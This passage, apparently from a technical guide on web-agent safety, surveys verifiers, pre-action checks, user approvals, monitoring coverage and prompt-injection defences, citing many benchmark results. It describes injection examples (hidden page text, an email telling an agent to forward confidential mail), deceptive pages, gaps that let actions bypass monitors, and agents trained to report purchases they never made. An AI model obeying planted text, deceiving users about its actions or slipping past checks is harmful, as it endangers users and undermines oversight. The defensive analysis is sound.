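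The lower figures may understate the true success rates, because the Universal Verifier rejects many real successes. The error rates from the two labelled sets can't be used to correct these figures, because at those rates an agent that completed every task would score only about 69%, and GPT-5 scored 71.0% on WebVoyager. The verifier must have rejected a smaller share of GPT-5's successes on WebVoyager than of Fara-7B's in the labelled sets, so each new agent and benchmark needs its own sample of human labels.

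### Choosing runs to train on

Developers also use verifiers to select training examples. If a verifier rejects a successful run, a good example is lost, but if it accepts a failed run, the agent learns to repeat the mistake. For example, an agent might add a ticket to the basket and announce that it has bought it. If the verifier accepts that run, training on it teaches the agent to report purchases it hasn't made. At WebJudge's rates in the first row, more than half of the selected runs would be failures.

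Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, trained a family of web agents on runs by a stronger agent built on GPT-5.4. A run had to pass three verifiers:

- **Correctness.** On live websites, the Universal Verifier's process score must be at least 0.8.
- **Efficiency.** A model looks for loops and unnecessary actions, and must rate the run at least 4 out of 5.
- **Critical points.** The agent must have consulted the user where it should have, for instance before a payment that the user had not authorised.

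The correctness filter uses the process score, so a run that stops at a login wall can become a training example, which is useful if the agent is to learn to stop and explain. But the process score is less reliable than the outcome verdict. On the 106 runs, it passed 20% of those that people considered badly executed and failed 29% of the good ones. At these rates, if 20% of all runs were good, 47% of the selected runs would be good. A strong teacher might make up for some of the verifier's errors by producing more good runs. If 80% were good, 93% of the selected runs would be.

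The teacher also can't practise real purchases on live sites. Awadallah and colleagues built six imitation sites, including email, a calendar and a marketplace, where the agent could take irreversible actions safely. For tasks that change something, a program compares the site's database before and after the run, and a model checks that the differences match the instruction and include nothing else. For the ticket, the comparison should show one order for at most $600. If it also showed an insurance order, the run would fail. For tasks that only ask for information, the verifier compares the agent's answer with one prepared in advance. The researchers consider the database check more reliable than the Universal Verifier and prefer imitation sites where a task allows it.

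The 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 model completed 63.4% of Online-Mind2Web tasks as judged by WebJudge, compared with 34.1% for Fara-7B. Awadallah and colleagues changed the teacher, the training sites and the verifiers together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the filters. On their own benchmark, WebTailBench v1.5, the new model scored 64.5% for process but only 32.3% for outcome. The process score may be somewhat too high, because a version of the Universal Verifier both selected the training runs and scored the results.

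Cui and colleagues isolated the verifier's effect more cleanly by training the same model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on the same 6,000 desktop tasks and changing only the verifier that rewarded its runs. Training with each verifier they tried raised the model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 22.4%. It reached 34.3% with VAGEN and 30.5% with the next best verifier, which also inspected the environment.

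## Checking an action before it is carried out

An action check runs after the model proposes a click and before the harness carries it out, while the harness can still drop the click without consequences. A verifier runs later, so if an agent mistakenly adds insurance to a ticket order, the verifier finds the error only after the airline has charged the card.

### What a check receives and returns

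Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, a benchmark for such checks, give the check three inputs: the user's instruction u, the state just before the action, sₜ₋₁, and the proposed action aₜ. For a web agent, the check turns these into one of three decisions:

check(u, sₜ₋₁, aₜ) → allow, block or ask

"Allow" means the harness carries out the action. "Block" means it drops the action and gives the model the reason, for example that the $605 total exceeds the $600 limit, so that the model can propose something else. "Ask" means the harness holds the action until the user decides.

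Many real checks receive only some of these inputs, and each missing input leaves a kind of mistake that the check cannot catch.

### Fixed rules

The simplest check is a rule that a developer writes in advance. For the ticket, it might be:

```
if the action would place an order:
    if the total is unknown or above $600, block
    otherwise, ask the user
```

Ordinary code can compare 605 with 600 and get the same answer every time. The first line is harder to check. The harness receives the model's request to click element 14, but it has to work out that the click would place an order. "Buy now" is easy to recognise, but clicking "Continue" might open a review page or charge the card.

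Developers therefore use fixed rules mostly for cases they can define exactly. Chrome has a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking and medical records, and asks the user before its agent opens one (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, examined three open-source web agents (Browser Use, Nanobrowser and Skyvern) and found that such agents commonly rely on lists of permitted and forbidden sites and refuse to open certain addresses, such as the browser's settings pages. People have to maintain these lists by hand, and the lists cover only part of the risk.

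A rule can also prohibit a whole type of action. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files, whatever permissions the user has given it. Claude could find the $580 fare, but the user would have to press "Buy now", so the safety check would not need to assess the price.

### Models trained to rate risk

To recognise a consequential button on an unfamiliar site, developers can train a model on examples. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, collected 4,939 actions from 193 websites. Annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that would change something, and rated each action's risk:

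| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Trivial effects that the user can undo at once | Following a link, typing a review without submitting it |
| Low | Minor, reversible effects on this user only | Adding an item to the cart, logging out |
| High | Significant or irreversible effects, or effects on other people | Posting a review, sending an email, deleting an account |

The trained model takes the page, the proposed action and the definitions of the risk levels as input, and returns a risk level. The user chooses whether the agent pauses at every low-risk action or only at high-risk ones.

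The key measure is recall on high-risk actions, the share of them that the model rates as high risk. Zheng and colleagues argue that even 95% would be too low for payments and legal commitments, because one risky action in 20 would still go through. Without special training, OpenAI's o3 recognised between 26% and 51% of the high-risk actions, depending on the test and the format of the page. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads screenshots, on 1,982 of the actions and tested it on the rest:

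| Source of the test actions | Accuracy over all three levels | High-risk recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that were also in the training data | 86.7% | 83.2% |
| New sites of a familiar kind | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| Little-visited sites | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| New kinds of site (social media and entertainment) | 75.2% | 66.8% |

The model missed a third of the high-risk actions on new kinds of websites. The untrained models in this comparison are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

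The models also raised false alarms. They rated a "Checkout" button as high risk, although it did not necessarily place an order. They also rated intermediate steps in a passport application as high risk, although only the final "Submit" had any legal effect.

WebGuard's model does not receive the user's request as input. It rates a click on "Buy now" as high risk whether the price is $580 or $700, so the harness can use the rating to decide when to stop and ask the user, but not to determine which purchase the user would accept.

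### A second model that reviews each action

A reviewing model also receives the user's request, so in principle it can distinguish a purchase the user wanted from one they didn't. In OSGuard, the reviewer reads the instruction, a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and classifies each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The harness blocks unrelated and unsafe actions.

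Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested reviewers on 324 actions from desktop tasks. People had labelled the actions using the same information the reviewers had. The best reviewer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of them correctly. Its published scores imply that it wrongly stopped about 3 of the 80 actions it should have allowed and let through about 24 of the 244 it should have stopped.

The reviewer helped much less when it supervised a working agent than these seemingly tolerable errors suggest. The researchers took 40 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete and changed the environment to create 45 versions, each with a tempting mistake. The instructions stayed the same, and every task could still be done safely. In one version, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also holds history from other sites that the agent should keep.

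| Result over 45 tasks | Agent alone | Agent with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed, but with harm | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Stopped after three rejected proposals | Not applicable | 4.4% |

Of the 17 harmful runs, the reviewer turned one into a safe success and stopped another. It also stopped one run that would have succeeded. Its accuracy on single actions from tasks of this kind was only 50%, which suggests that the details that mislead the agent also mislead the reviewer. In the ticket example, the airline might have already ticked a box for insurance. An agent that overlooks the box will propose clicking "Buy now", which looks harmless, and a reviewer that also overlooks it will approve the click.

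The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the test used 45 tasks and ran each one once. But the result suggests that accuracy on single actions is not enough to judge a check.

Checking each action does not have to slow the agent down much. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes PolicyGuard-4B, a small model that compares proposed actions with a written policy. Each check took an average of 26.8 milliseconds, while the agent needed 2.86 seconds per action. PolicyGuard-4B blocked 72% of the proposed actions that broke the policy. The share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy rose from 10.2% to 16.3%, so most tasks still ended in failure or a violation.

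### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

A reviewer that reads the page can also fall for instructions that someone has planted there. Google designed Chrome's reviewer, the User Alignment Critic, to avoid this. Parker, of Chrome's security team, describes it as a separate Gemini-based model that works in these steps:

1. The planner, the agent's main model, reads the page and proposes an action.
2. The critic receives metadata about the action, meaning a description of it without the unfiltered content of the page.
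3. The critic decides whether the action serves the user's goal, and approves or vetoes it.
4. After a veto, the critic gives the planner feedback, and the planner tries again. If this keeps failing, the planner can return control to the user.

Because the critic never reads the page, text on the page cannot reach it directly. The three kinds of reviewer therefore differ in what they know:

| Check | User's request | Page | Proposed action |
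|---|---|---|---|
| WebGuard | No | Yes | Yes |
| OSGuard's reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User Alignment Critic | Yes | No | Metadata only |

The protection has a cost, which Parker acknowledges by noting that the critic has less context. Google does not list the metadata, so suppose that for the ticket it says "click the button 'Buy now' on the airline's site". The critic could then judge some mistakes but not others:

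| Mistake | Could the critic catch it? |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to open the user's mailbox | Yes, because the purchase does not require it |
| The agent tries to buy a hotel room | Yes, if the metadata names the site or the item |
| The fare has risen to $700 | No |
| A $25 card fee brings the total to $605 | No |
| The ticket is for 13 March instead of 14 March | No |
| The airline has already ticked the insurance box | No |

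The last four depend on facts found only on the page. Google could add the total to the metadata, but if the planner supplied it and had misread the page, the critic would use the wrong figure. The harness could instead copy the total from the DOM as a plain number. The critic could then compare 605 with 600, and a number leaves little room for planted instructions. The harness would still have to find the right number among several on the page.

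*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that giving a check more information cannot worsen the best balance it could reach between missed harms and false blocks, provided that nobody tampers with the information. Web pages do not meet that condition. When Ray added one misleading phrase to the text that 11 judge models read, the rate of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of them. A system could use the page's information and still limit the effect of tampering by running two checks, either of which could stop the action. One would judge whether the action fits the goal without seeing the page, and the other would read the page and compare its facts with the request.

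Parker's post gives no error rates for the critic, so readers cannot tell how many harmful actions it stops or how often it blocks harmless ones.

### Handing the decision to the user

When a check cannot settle a question, it can pass the decision to the user. A step where the agent should do this is called a critical point. Developers can train the agent to stop at these points, as Microsoft did with Fara-1.5, but a check outside the agent still works when the agent misses one.

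According to Parker, Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on the sensitive list and before it signs in with a saved password. Parker also says that before a purchase, a message or another consequential action, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or have the user complete the step. The check on sensitive sites depends only on a list, so it should work every time for the sites on it. But a list of banking and medical sites may not include an airline, and the pause before a purchase depends on Chrome recognising the payment step.

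The user can also stop the task or take over the browser at any time. Taking over is useful for steps that the agent should not see or do, such as entering a card number. A work log in the side panel lists each step as it happens.

Claude in Chrome lets the user choose among three modes, which differ in how often it asks for approval. In manual mode, it asks before each action or, in an older version of the side panel, presents a plan for the user to approve. In automatic mode, it reviews each action itself and blocks those it considers unsafe. If blocks keep occurring, it returns to asking about every step. In the third mode, it does not pause for approval, and its actions are not checked automatically. Anthropic recommends supervising closely or returning to manual mode when money or important files are involved.

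An approval can cover anything from a single click to weeks of activity. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the agent in ChatGPT's browser needs the user's permission by default before it uses a website. OpenAI's Dots require the user to confirm each purchase. For sign-ins, Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves a saved login once and the Dot then stays signed in until the session expires.

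| The user approves | What the approval covers |
|---|---|
| "Allow this action" in Claude in Chrome | One action |
| A purchase by a dot | One purchase |
| A saved login for a dot | Everything the dot does in the account until the session ends, unless another rule applies |
| "Always allow actions on this site" in Claude in Chrome | Later actions on the site, except protected ones such as downloads |

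With 1Password's tool for Claude, the user approves a sign-in request and 1Password fills in the password directly, so the model never sees it. But once the agent is signed in to an airline's site, for example, it may be able to use a saved card or cancel a booking. A harness should therefore treat permission to sign in and permission to buy as separate decisions.

The page can also change while the user is deciding whether to approve an action. Suppose the user sees "$580" in the request and approves it two minutes later. The harness should tie the approval to that flight at that total, reread the page before clicking, and ask again if the total has gone up.

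### Whether people notice a problem

Asking the user helps only if the user reads the request. Kim and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause decision fatigue, and that people without security knowledge may approve risky actions blindly or reject harmless ones. These concerns are plausible, but they do not measure how often such problems occur with web agents.

There is some indirect evidence that people miss details. In tests of the Universal Verifier, annotators often changed a verdict from success to failure after reading the verifier's reasoning, and at least some of these changes corrected oversights. The annotators were reviewing runs as a job, with no pressure to finish a purchase. However, the tests did not measure how often users would miss a wrong total.

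Approval could become a habit if most requests are false alarms, because a user who has approved dozens of harmless actions has little reason to read the next request closely. Suppose 1% of proposed actions are harmful, and a check asks the user to approve each action it flags. If it flags 72% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, then in 1,000 actions it flags about 7 harmful ones and 20 harmless ones, so nearly three out of four requests are false alarms. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, that share rises to more than 96%.

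Developers can change how often the agent asks for approval and what it shows the user. Kim and colleagues recommend explaining the intended action, its risks and its consequences. The ticket buyer can't judge a request like "Allow Claude to click element 14?" but would easily notice the problem in "Pay $605, including a $25 card fee? Your limit was $600." Agents can also remember a choice so that they ask less often. This is reasonable for opening the airline's site but not for buying the ticket, because the purchase request is the only one that protects the user's money.

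### How small error rates add up

A web agent may take 30 actions to buy a ticket, and a check on every action has 30 chances to interrupt a harmless run. If the check wrongly stops a share α of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false block in H actions is:

1 − (1 − α)ᴴ

A check that wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions (α = 2%) would interrupt about 45% of harmless tasks that take 30 actions (H = 30), because 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45.

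Measured false-block rates are often higher. *SafePred* (2026) compares four checks on every step of recorded agent runs, and their rates range from 2.5% to 6.2%.

| False blocks per action | Tasks interrupted, 10 actions | Tasks interrupted, 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 6% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 53% |
| 6.2% | 47% | 85% |

Real errors are not fully independent. A check that misclassifies actions on one airline's checkout page may block every click there, so the false blocks fall on fewer tasks and make those harder to finish. Longer tasks should still be affected more, and *WebAgentGuard* (2026) reports this pattern. Its guard slightly lowered task success overall, and the drop was larger on shopping tasks than on map tasks, which take fewer actions.

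Missed harms add up in the same way. If a share q of proposed actions is harmful and the check misses a share β of these, Ray gives the probability that at least one gets through as:

1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ

Suppose 1% of actions are harmful and the check misses 28% of them. Over 30 actions, the check lowers the probability that the agent carries out at least one harmful action from 26% to 8%. This assumes that blocking one action does not affect the next.

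This calculation is a reason to check fewer actions more carefully. If the harness applies the check with a 2% false-alarm rate only to the two steps that matter most, such as signing in and paying, it interrupts about 4% of harmless tasks. Recognising those steps is again difficult, and a harmful click that the harness misclassifies as ordinary is not checked.

### Which rules a check can enforce

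No action check, however accurate, can enforce every rule. Ray studies checks that must decide before an irreversible action and must never interfere with a run that obeys the rule. Such a check can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes certain at a particular action, whatever the agent does afterwards. Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. To enforce one, the check must remember what has happened so far and refuse the action that would make the violation certain.

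A check that runs before each action can enforce a rule such as "spend no more than $600 in total" by keeping a running total and blocking any payment that would exceed the limit. It can also enforce "after the user withdraws permission, send nothing more". It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it must decide on the payment before the confirmation is due. If it allows the payment, it cannot undo it if no confirmation arrives, and if it blocks the payment, it stops a run that might have been fine.

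A developer can sometimes replace an unenforceable rule with a narrower one that can be enforced. For example, the rule "Make no second payment until the airline has confirmed the first" would stop an agent from buying a duplicate ticket after an error page, although it would not guarantee that the first confirmation ever arrives.

The guarantee also depends on the facts the check receives. Ray's proof assumes that the check can get every fact the rule mentions, such as the amount of each payment. For the ticket, the check needs the full price. If the page omits the card fee, even a correct comparison with $600 can give the wrong answer. Rules about meaning, such as "send no private information to strangers", need a model to interpret them, so the check has an error rate instead of a guarantee.

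Ray also examines the written rules. If the rule language is flexible enough, no program can determine in every case whether a set of rules will ever block anything. A program can determine this for simpler rules, including spending limits per recipient and bans that apply after the user withdraws permission. Developers who use only such rules can have software check that each one can block something.

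When a model has to judge, a lower miss rate usually means more false blocks. Ray measured this with an agent in 949 runs per version, where attackers tried to redirect it:

| Version | Actions blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Light check | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict check | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict check prevented most attacks but blocked nearly four in five actions. The light check's improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The tests used tool-using agents built on a small model, so the numbers do not apply to a current web agent.

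When Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without the strict check, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. Blocking an action changes what the agent tries next, and occasionally the next attempt is worse. Recordings of unchecked runs therefore cannot show how safe an agent will be with a check on. Like OSGuard, Ray's tests support measuring a check with a live agent that can respond to it.

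### Actions that never reach a check

A check can judge only the actions that pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) studied this limit for general-purpose agents, which may run programs and use files as well as call tools. They listed 15 paths from a model's decision to an effect on the world, then identified the paths that each of seven common arrangements of checks would cover.

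In its simplest form, a gateway, which inspects traffic between the harness and its tools, covers only one of the 15 paths. Checks built into the harness cover five. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover at least 13, but it detects only low-level events such as a program opening a file, so it would have difficulty distinguishing a $580 purchase from any other network connection. Five of the paths bypass every check above the kernel, so combining those checks does not close them.

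Toyoda and colleagues then ran 15 test actions and compared each check's records with what a separate sensor observed. With both a gateway check and a harness check in place, eight of the 15 actions took effect without going through either. Their kernel check also missed eight, because it monitored fewer events than it could have from its position. The test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the coverage table is based on analysis rather than testing. An action also counts as checked if it went through a checkpoint, even if the decision made there was wrong.

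Checking every action is simpler for a web agent that can only click and type, because all its actions pass through the harness. It is harder when the agent can also run scripts or has a whole computer, as OpenAI's Dots do. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before a dot acts, along with rules that users can write. How much protection this gives depends partly on which of the dot's actions are checked.

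Checking every action may still miss useful evidence. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that recent models more often got past a monitor that was given only their actions.

### Logs and warnings over a whole run

A monitor can also search a log of the agent's actions for problems that no single step reveals, such as repeated attempts to submit the same payment form.

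Kim and colleagues found that none of the three web agents they surveyed asked for human approval at high-impact steps, although the three coding agents in the survey did. The web agents kept logs for people to read afterwards, but none used software to search the logs for suspicious behaviour. The survey covers versions from around late 2025, and these projects change quickly, so later versions may have added both features.

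Reading a log after the run can help people find out why the agent bought a ticket, or cancel it within the airline's free cancellation period. During the run, the log protects people only if someone is watching it. Chrome shows its work log as the agent works, but users usually delegate a task so they can do something else.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use past runs to warn of trouble in advance. Their program describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts and counts how often each combination leads to the next. From these counts, it estimates the probability that the run will stay safe, and it intervenes when:

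P(the run stays safe | current state) < θ

For the ticket, the facts might include whether the agent has read the final total and whether the insurance box is ticked. If 20 of 100 past runs that reached the payment page without a recorded total ended in an unwanted purchase, the estimated chance of avoiding one would be 80%. If the developer had set the threshold θ at 90%, the monitor would step in before the agent proposed to pay.

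In tests on simulated household robots, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of completed tasks. Stopping the agent outright reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but preserved fewer completed tasks. Wang and colleagues did not test web agents, and websites differ from one another more than kitchens do. For a web agent, a developer would have to choose facts that mean the same thing on every airline's site and collect enough runs to estimate the probabilities.

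### When a check does not answer in time

A reviewing model can be slow or unavailable, and a user can walk away from the screen. The harness must then either carry out the action without an answer or hold it.

In Ray's model, blocking is a safe default because an action that never happens cannot break the kinds of rule a check can enforce. But that result does not account for delay or retries. If the harness blocks every action whenever the reviewer is slow, the agent may lose a fare that the airline is holding for ten minutes, or keep trying other ways to finish the task. Letting actions through without waiting for the reviewer would remove the check when the system is overloaded.

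A sensible default depends on what the pending action could do:

| Pending action | If no answer arrives |
|---|---|
| Scroll or read a page the agent may already use | Go ahead |
| Tick a box on an unsent form | Go ahead, and check the whole form before submission |
| Sign in to an account | Wait, then ask the user |
| Click "Buy now" | Do not click; ask the user and read the total again |

These choices are based on the size of the possible loss, though none of the tests described here measured them. A user who misses a $580 fare may lose some money and time, while an unreviewed click may leave them with a ticket they cannot return.

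The harness should report to the model that the check returned no result, so that the model does not treat the delay as a judgment about the purchase and start looking for a substitute. It should also discard late answers. If the reviewer allows the click after the harness has stopped waiting, the approval refers to an old page, and the total may have changed since. A request for the user to approve a $580 payment should also expire if the user does not answer, and the agent should report that it has not bought the ticket.

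## Pages that try to give the agent orders

Most of the failures described so far were accidents, such as a fare that rose while the model was reasoning or a fee below the visible part of the page. But some web pages contain text written to take control of an agent. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it succeeds if the model follows the text as though it came from the user.

For a harmless example, suppose the airline's page shows travellers' reviews below the fare. One review ends with a request, in white letters on a white background, that any AI assistant reading it finish its answer with a short poem about clouds. The ticket buyer can't see the request, but the agent receives it in the accessibility tree. If the agent buys the ticket and then adds a poem, it has followed a stranger's order. Anthropic describes a more serious case, in which an agent is drafting replies to emails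 and one email contains invisible instructions to forward confidential messages to an outside address.

### One channel for the user and the page

The usual formula for an agent's step, aₜ = π(g, oₜ, hₜ), separates the user's goal g from the observation oₜ, but the model receives both in a single sequence of tokens. The harness marks where the user's message ends and the page begins with more tokens in that sequence. Whether the model treats the page as information or as a request depends on its training.

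Databases used to have a similar weakness. Programs inserted customers' text directly into database commands, so a customer could type something that the database would run. Developers solved this with prepared statements, which send the command and the customer's text separately, so the database always treats the text as data. Language models have no built-in separation between commands and data.

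Booking forms are full of legitimate instructions, such as "enter your name exactly as it appears in your passport", and an agent has to follow them to buy a ticket. Developers therefore can't simply train the model to ignore every instruction on a page. The model has to judge whether an instruction serves the task its user set.

Browsing makes the problem worse because any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry planted text, and an agent that obeys it can fill in forms, open URLs and download files. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because text planted on one public page can compromise any agent that processes it (Anthropic, *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, 2026). Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data through planted text without any action by the user.

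### Deception without an order

A page can also mislead an agent without giving it an order. If the airline's page lists $580 as the full price and the site then adds a $25 card fee, the agent may buy a ticket that exceeds the $600 limit. The agent is still pursuing the user's goal but relying on a false fact, whereas an injection is meant to change the goal. A filter that looks for planted instructions will not detect the false price.

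Many frauds against people work through false trust, urgency or promised rewards, which security researchers call social engineering. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, tested whether the same methods work on web agents. They describe each case with two values:

- α is 0 if the page contradicts something the agent already knows, such as the airline's real web address, and 1 if it does not.
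- γ is +1 if the action that the page requests belongs to the user's task, 0 if it only appears to, and −1 if it conflicts with the task.

Entering the passenger's name to book the flight has a γ of +1. Entering a bank card number in a customer survey that pops up during the booking would have a γ of 0, because the survey looks like part of the process but asks for more than it needs. The researchers count a risky action as a successful deception unless α is 1 and γ is +1.

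In one study, researchers built test pages that combined five kinds of persuasion with four kinds of harmful action, such as disclosing personal data or downloading a malicious file, and placed them in everyday tasks like shopping and travel planning. The pages deceived five open-source agents, including Browser Use, Skyvern and Agent-E, 67.5% of the time on average. All five agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how often the same pages would deceive current agents.

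Wu and colleagues also built a check that tests both kinds of consistency before the agent acts. It lowered the success of the attacks by up to 78.1% on average and added 7.7% to the running time. The check compares the action with the user's goal, so it does not need to find a command in the page.

### Training the model to resist

One defence is to train the model to ignore planted instructions. Anthropic trains Claude to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good behaviour. Some of the tasks use simulated web content that contains planted instructions. Claude earns a reward when it identifies them and refuses to comply, even if they sound official or urgent.

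This protection works in every harness that uses the model, but the model learned it from training, so an attack unlike those in the training may still work. It can also depend on how the text reaches the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Yet according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), it became worse at resisting malicious instructions in text that users paste into the conversation.

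That weakness is consistent with the cause of the problem, because pasted text arrives inside the user's own message, where the model is most likely to follow instructions. A ticket buyer who copies a fare offer from an email into the chat may therefore have less protection than if the agent had read the same words on a web page.

### Scanning each page

Developers can also add a separate classifier that looks for text resembling a planted instruction. The harness sends each captured page to both the model and the classifier, which checks it while the model reasons. If the classifier finds such text, the harness can hold back the model's action. Anthropic calls its classifiers of this kind probes, and designed them to look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive page elements as well as openly worded commands. The probes are also designed to change how Claude behaves when they detect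 an attack.

How much scanning helps varies a great deal. These are the shares of attack attempts that succeeded in three of Anthropic's tests:

| Test | Model alone | With scanning and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome extension, Opus 4.5, original safeguards | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Chrome extension, Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Controlling a desktop, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% |

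The Chrome extension's original safeguards did almost nothing to stop this attacker, while the improved ones blocked most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In the desktop test, the attacker succeeded in 7 of the 14 scenarios without the probes and 8 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A classifier can miss an instruction in an unfamiliar form, or one that an attacker has split across several pages so that no single page looks suspicious. It can also raise a false alarm when an agent researching prompt injection needs to read a news article that quotes an example.

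Anthropic's strongest protection, auto mode, combines the probes with a second classifier that examines outgoing actions, much as Chrome's User Alignment Critic does. An attack has to get past both, so if each layer missed 5% of attacks and their errors were independent, only 0.25% would get through. In practice, the errors may not be independent. If a planted sentence leads the agent to choose a $595 flight instead of the $580 one, the action looks just like what the user requested, so the second classifier would have little basis for flagging it.

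### Claude's browser results, 2025 to 2026

The first attack success rate Anthropic published for Claude in Chrome, in 2025, was 23.6% without safeguards. Later that year, Anthropic tested the extension with an automated attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Opus 4.5 followed 8.0% of the attacks on its own and 1.4% with the improved safeguards.

For 2026, Anthropic used attacks by professional red-teamers, people whose job is to break a system in order to find its weaknesses. The test had 129 web environments that the models had never seen in training, with ten attempts in each. The Opus 5 system card gives these results with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

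| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments broken at least once, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

The 8.0% figure for Opus 4.5 and the 31.5% figure for Opus 4.8 come from tests with different attackers and environments, so the increase does not show that Claude became easier to attack. Results within the 2026 test can be compared, and they show a large improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. More capable models were not necessarily more resistant. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, did far worse without safeguards than Sonnet 5.

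The zeros apply to auto mode, which a user may not have switched on. When it is off, the probes are the protection that remains, and there is no browser result for the probes alone. The test ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can operate a browser. Anthropic notes that Cowork always uses the probes, so nobody uses it in the unprotected form that the middle columns describe.

Every environment contained an attack, and Anthropic chose the environments so that the agent would always see it. The test therefore cannot measure how often auto mode stops an agent doing harmless work.

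If attacks could break 2.3% of environments like these, a sample of 129 would still, by chance, contain no broken ones about 5% of the time.

The July figures are no longer the most recent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, rates that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported an improvement in the small model Claude Haiku 5.5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the November system card for Fable 5.2 has a section devoted to prompt injection.

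### Why two attack rates are rarely comparable

In Anthropic's browser test, which allowed 100 attempts, 1.4% of individual attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked. A benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan also allowed 100 attempts, but its 63% success rate is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the rate on the same benchmark was 4.7% for a single attempt and 33.6% for ten.

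An attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts, just as an action check's errors accumulate over many actions. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance per attempt would become 38% over ten attempts and 99% over 100. The measured 63% is much lower, which suggests that attacks almost never worked in some scenarios and worked repeatedly in others. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6 controlled a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, while 78.6% of attackers succeeded when given 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards.

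Counting by attempt or by scenario can also change how two models compare. In the browser test without safeguards, about 48 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 12 of those against Sonnet 5, so Opus 5 was four times as vulnerable per attempt. The models were closer by scenario, with successes in 11 environments for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5. An attacker willing to try ten times in each environment would therefore have succeeded in nearly as many against Sonnet 5 as against Opus 5.

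The results for Opus 5 alone range from 0% to 32.5%:

| Test of Opus 5, with extended reasoning | What the rate counts | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's collected attacks | One attempt | Off | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan's collected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | Off | 2.0% |
| Coding | Every attempt | Off | 0.56% |
| Coding | Scenarios with a success in 200 attempts | Off | 32.5% |
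| Browser | Every attempt | Off | 3.70% |
| Browser | Environments with a success in 10 attempts | Off | 8.5% |
| Browser | Either | Auto mode | 0% |

The first two rows use a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan collected in a public competition with partners including the UK AI Security Institute. A fixed set lets different companies' models face the same attacks, but Anthropic warns that a model may do well against known patterns and still be vulnerable to new ones. An adaptive attacker changes its approach according to what the model does, but the tests prepared this attacker differently. In the desktop test, the attacking program practised directly on the test cases, while in the coding test it practised on earlier models and then used the same methods on the new ones.

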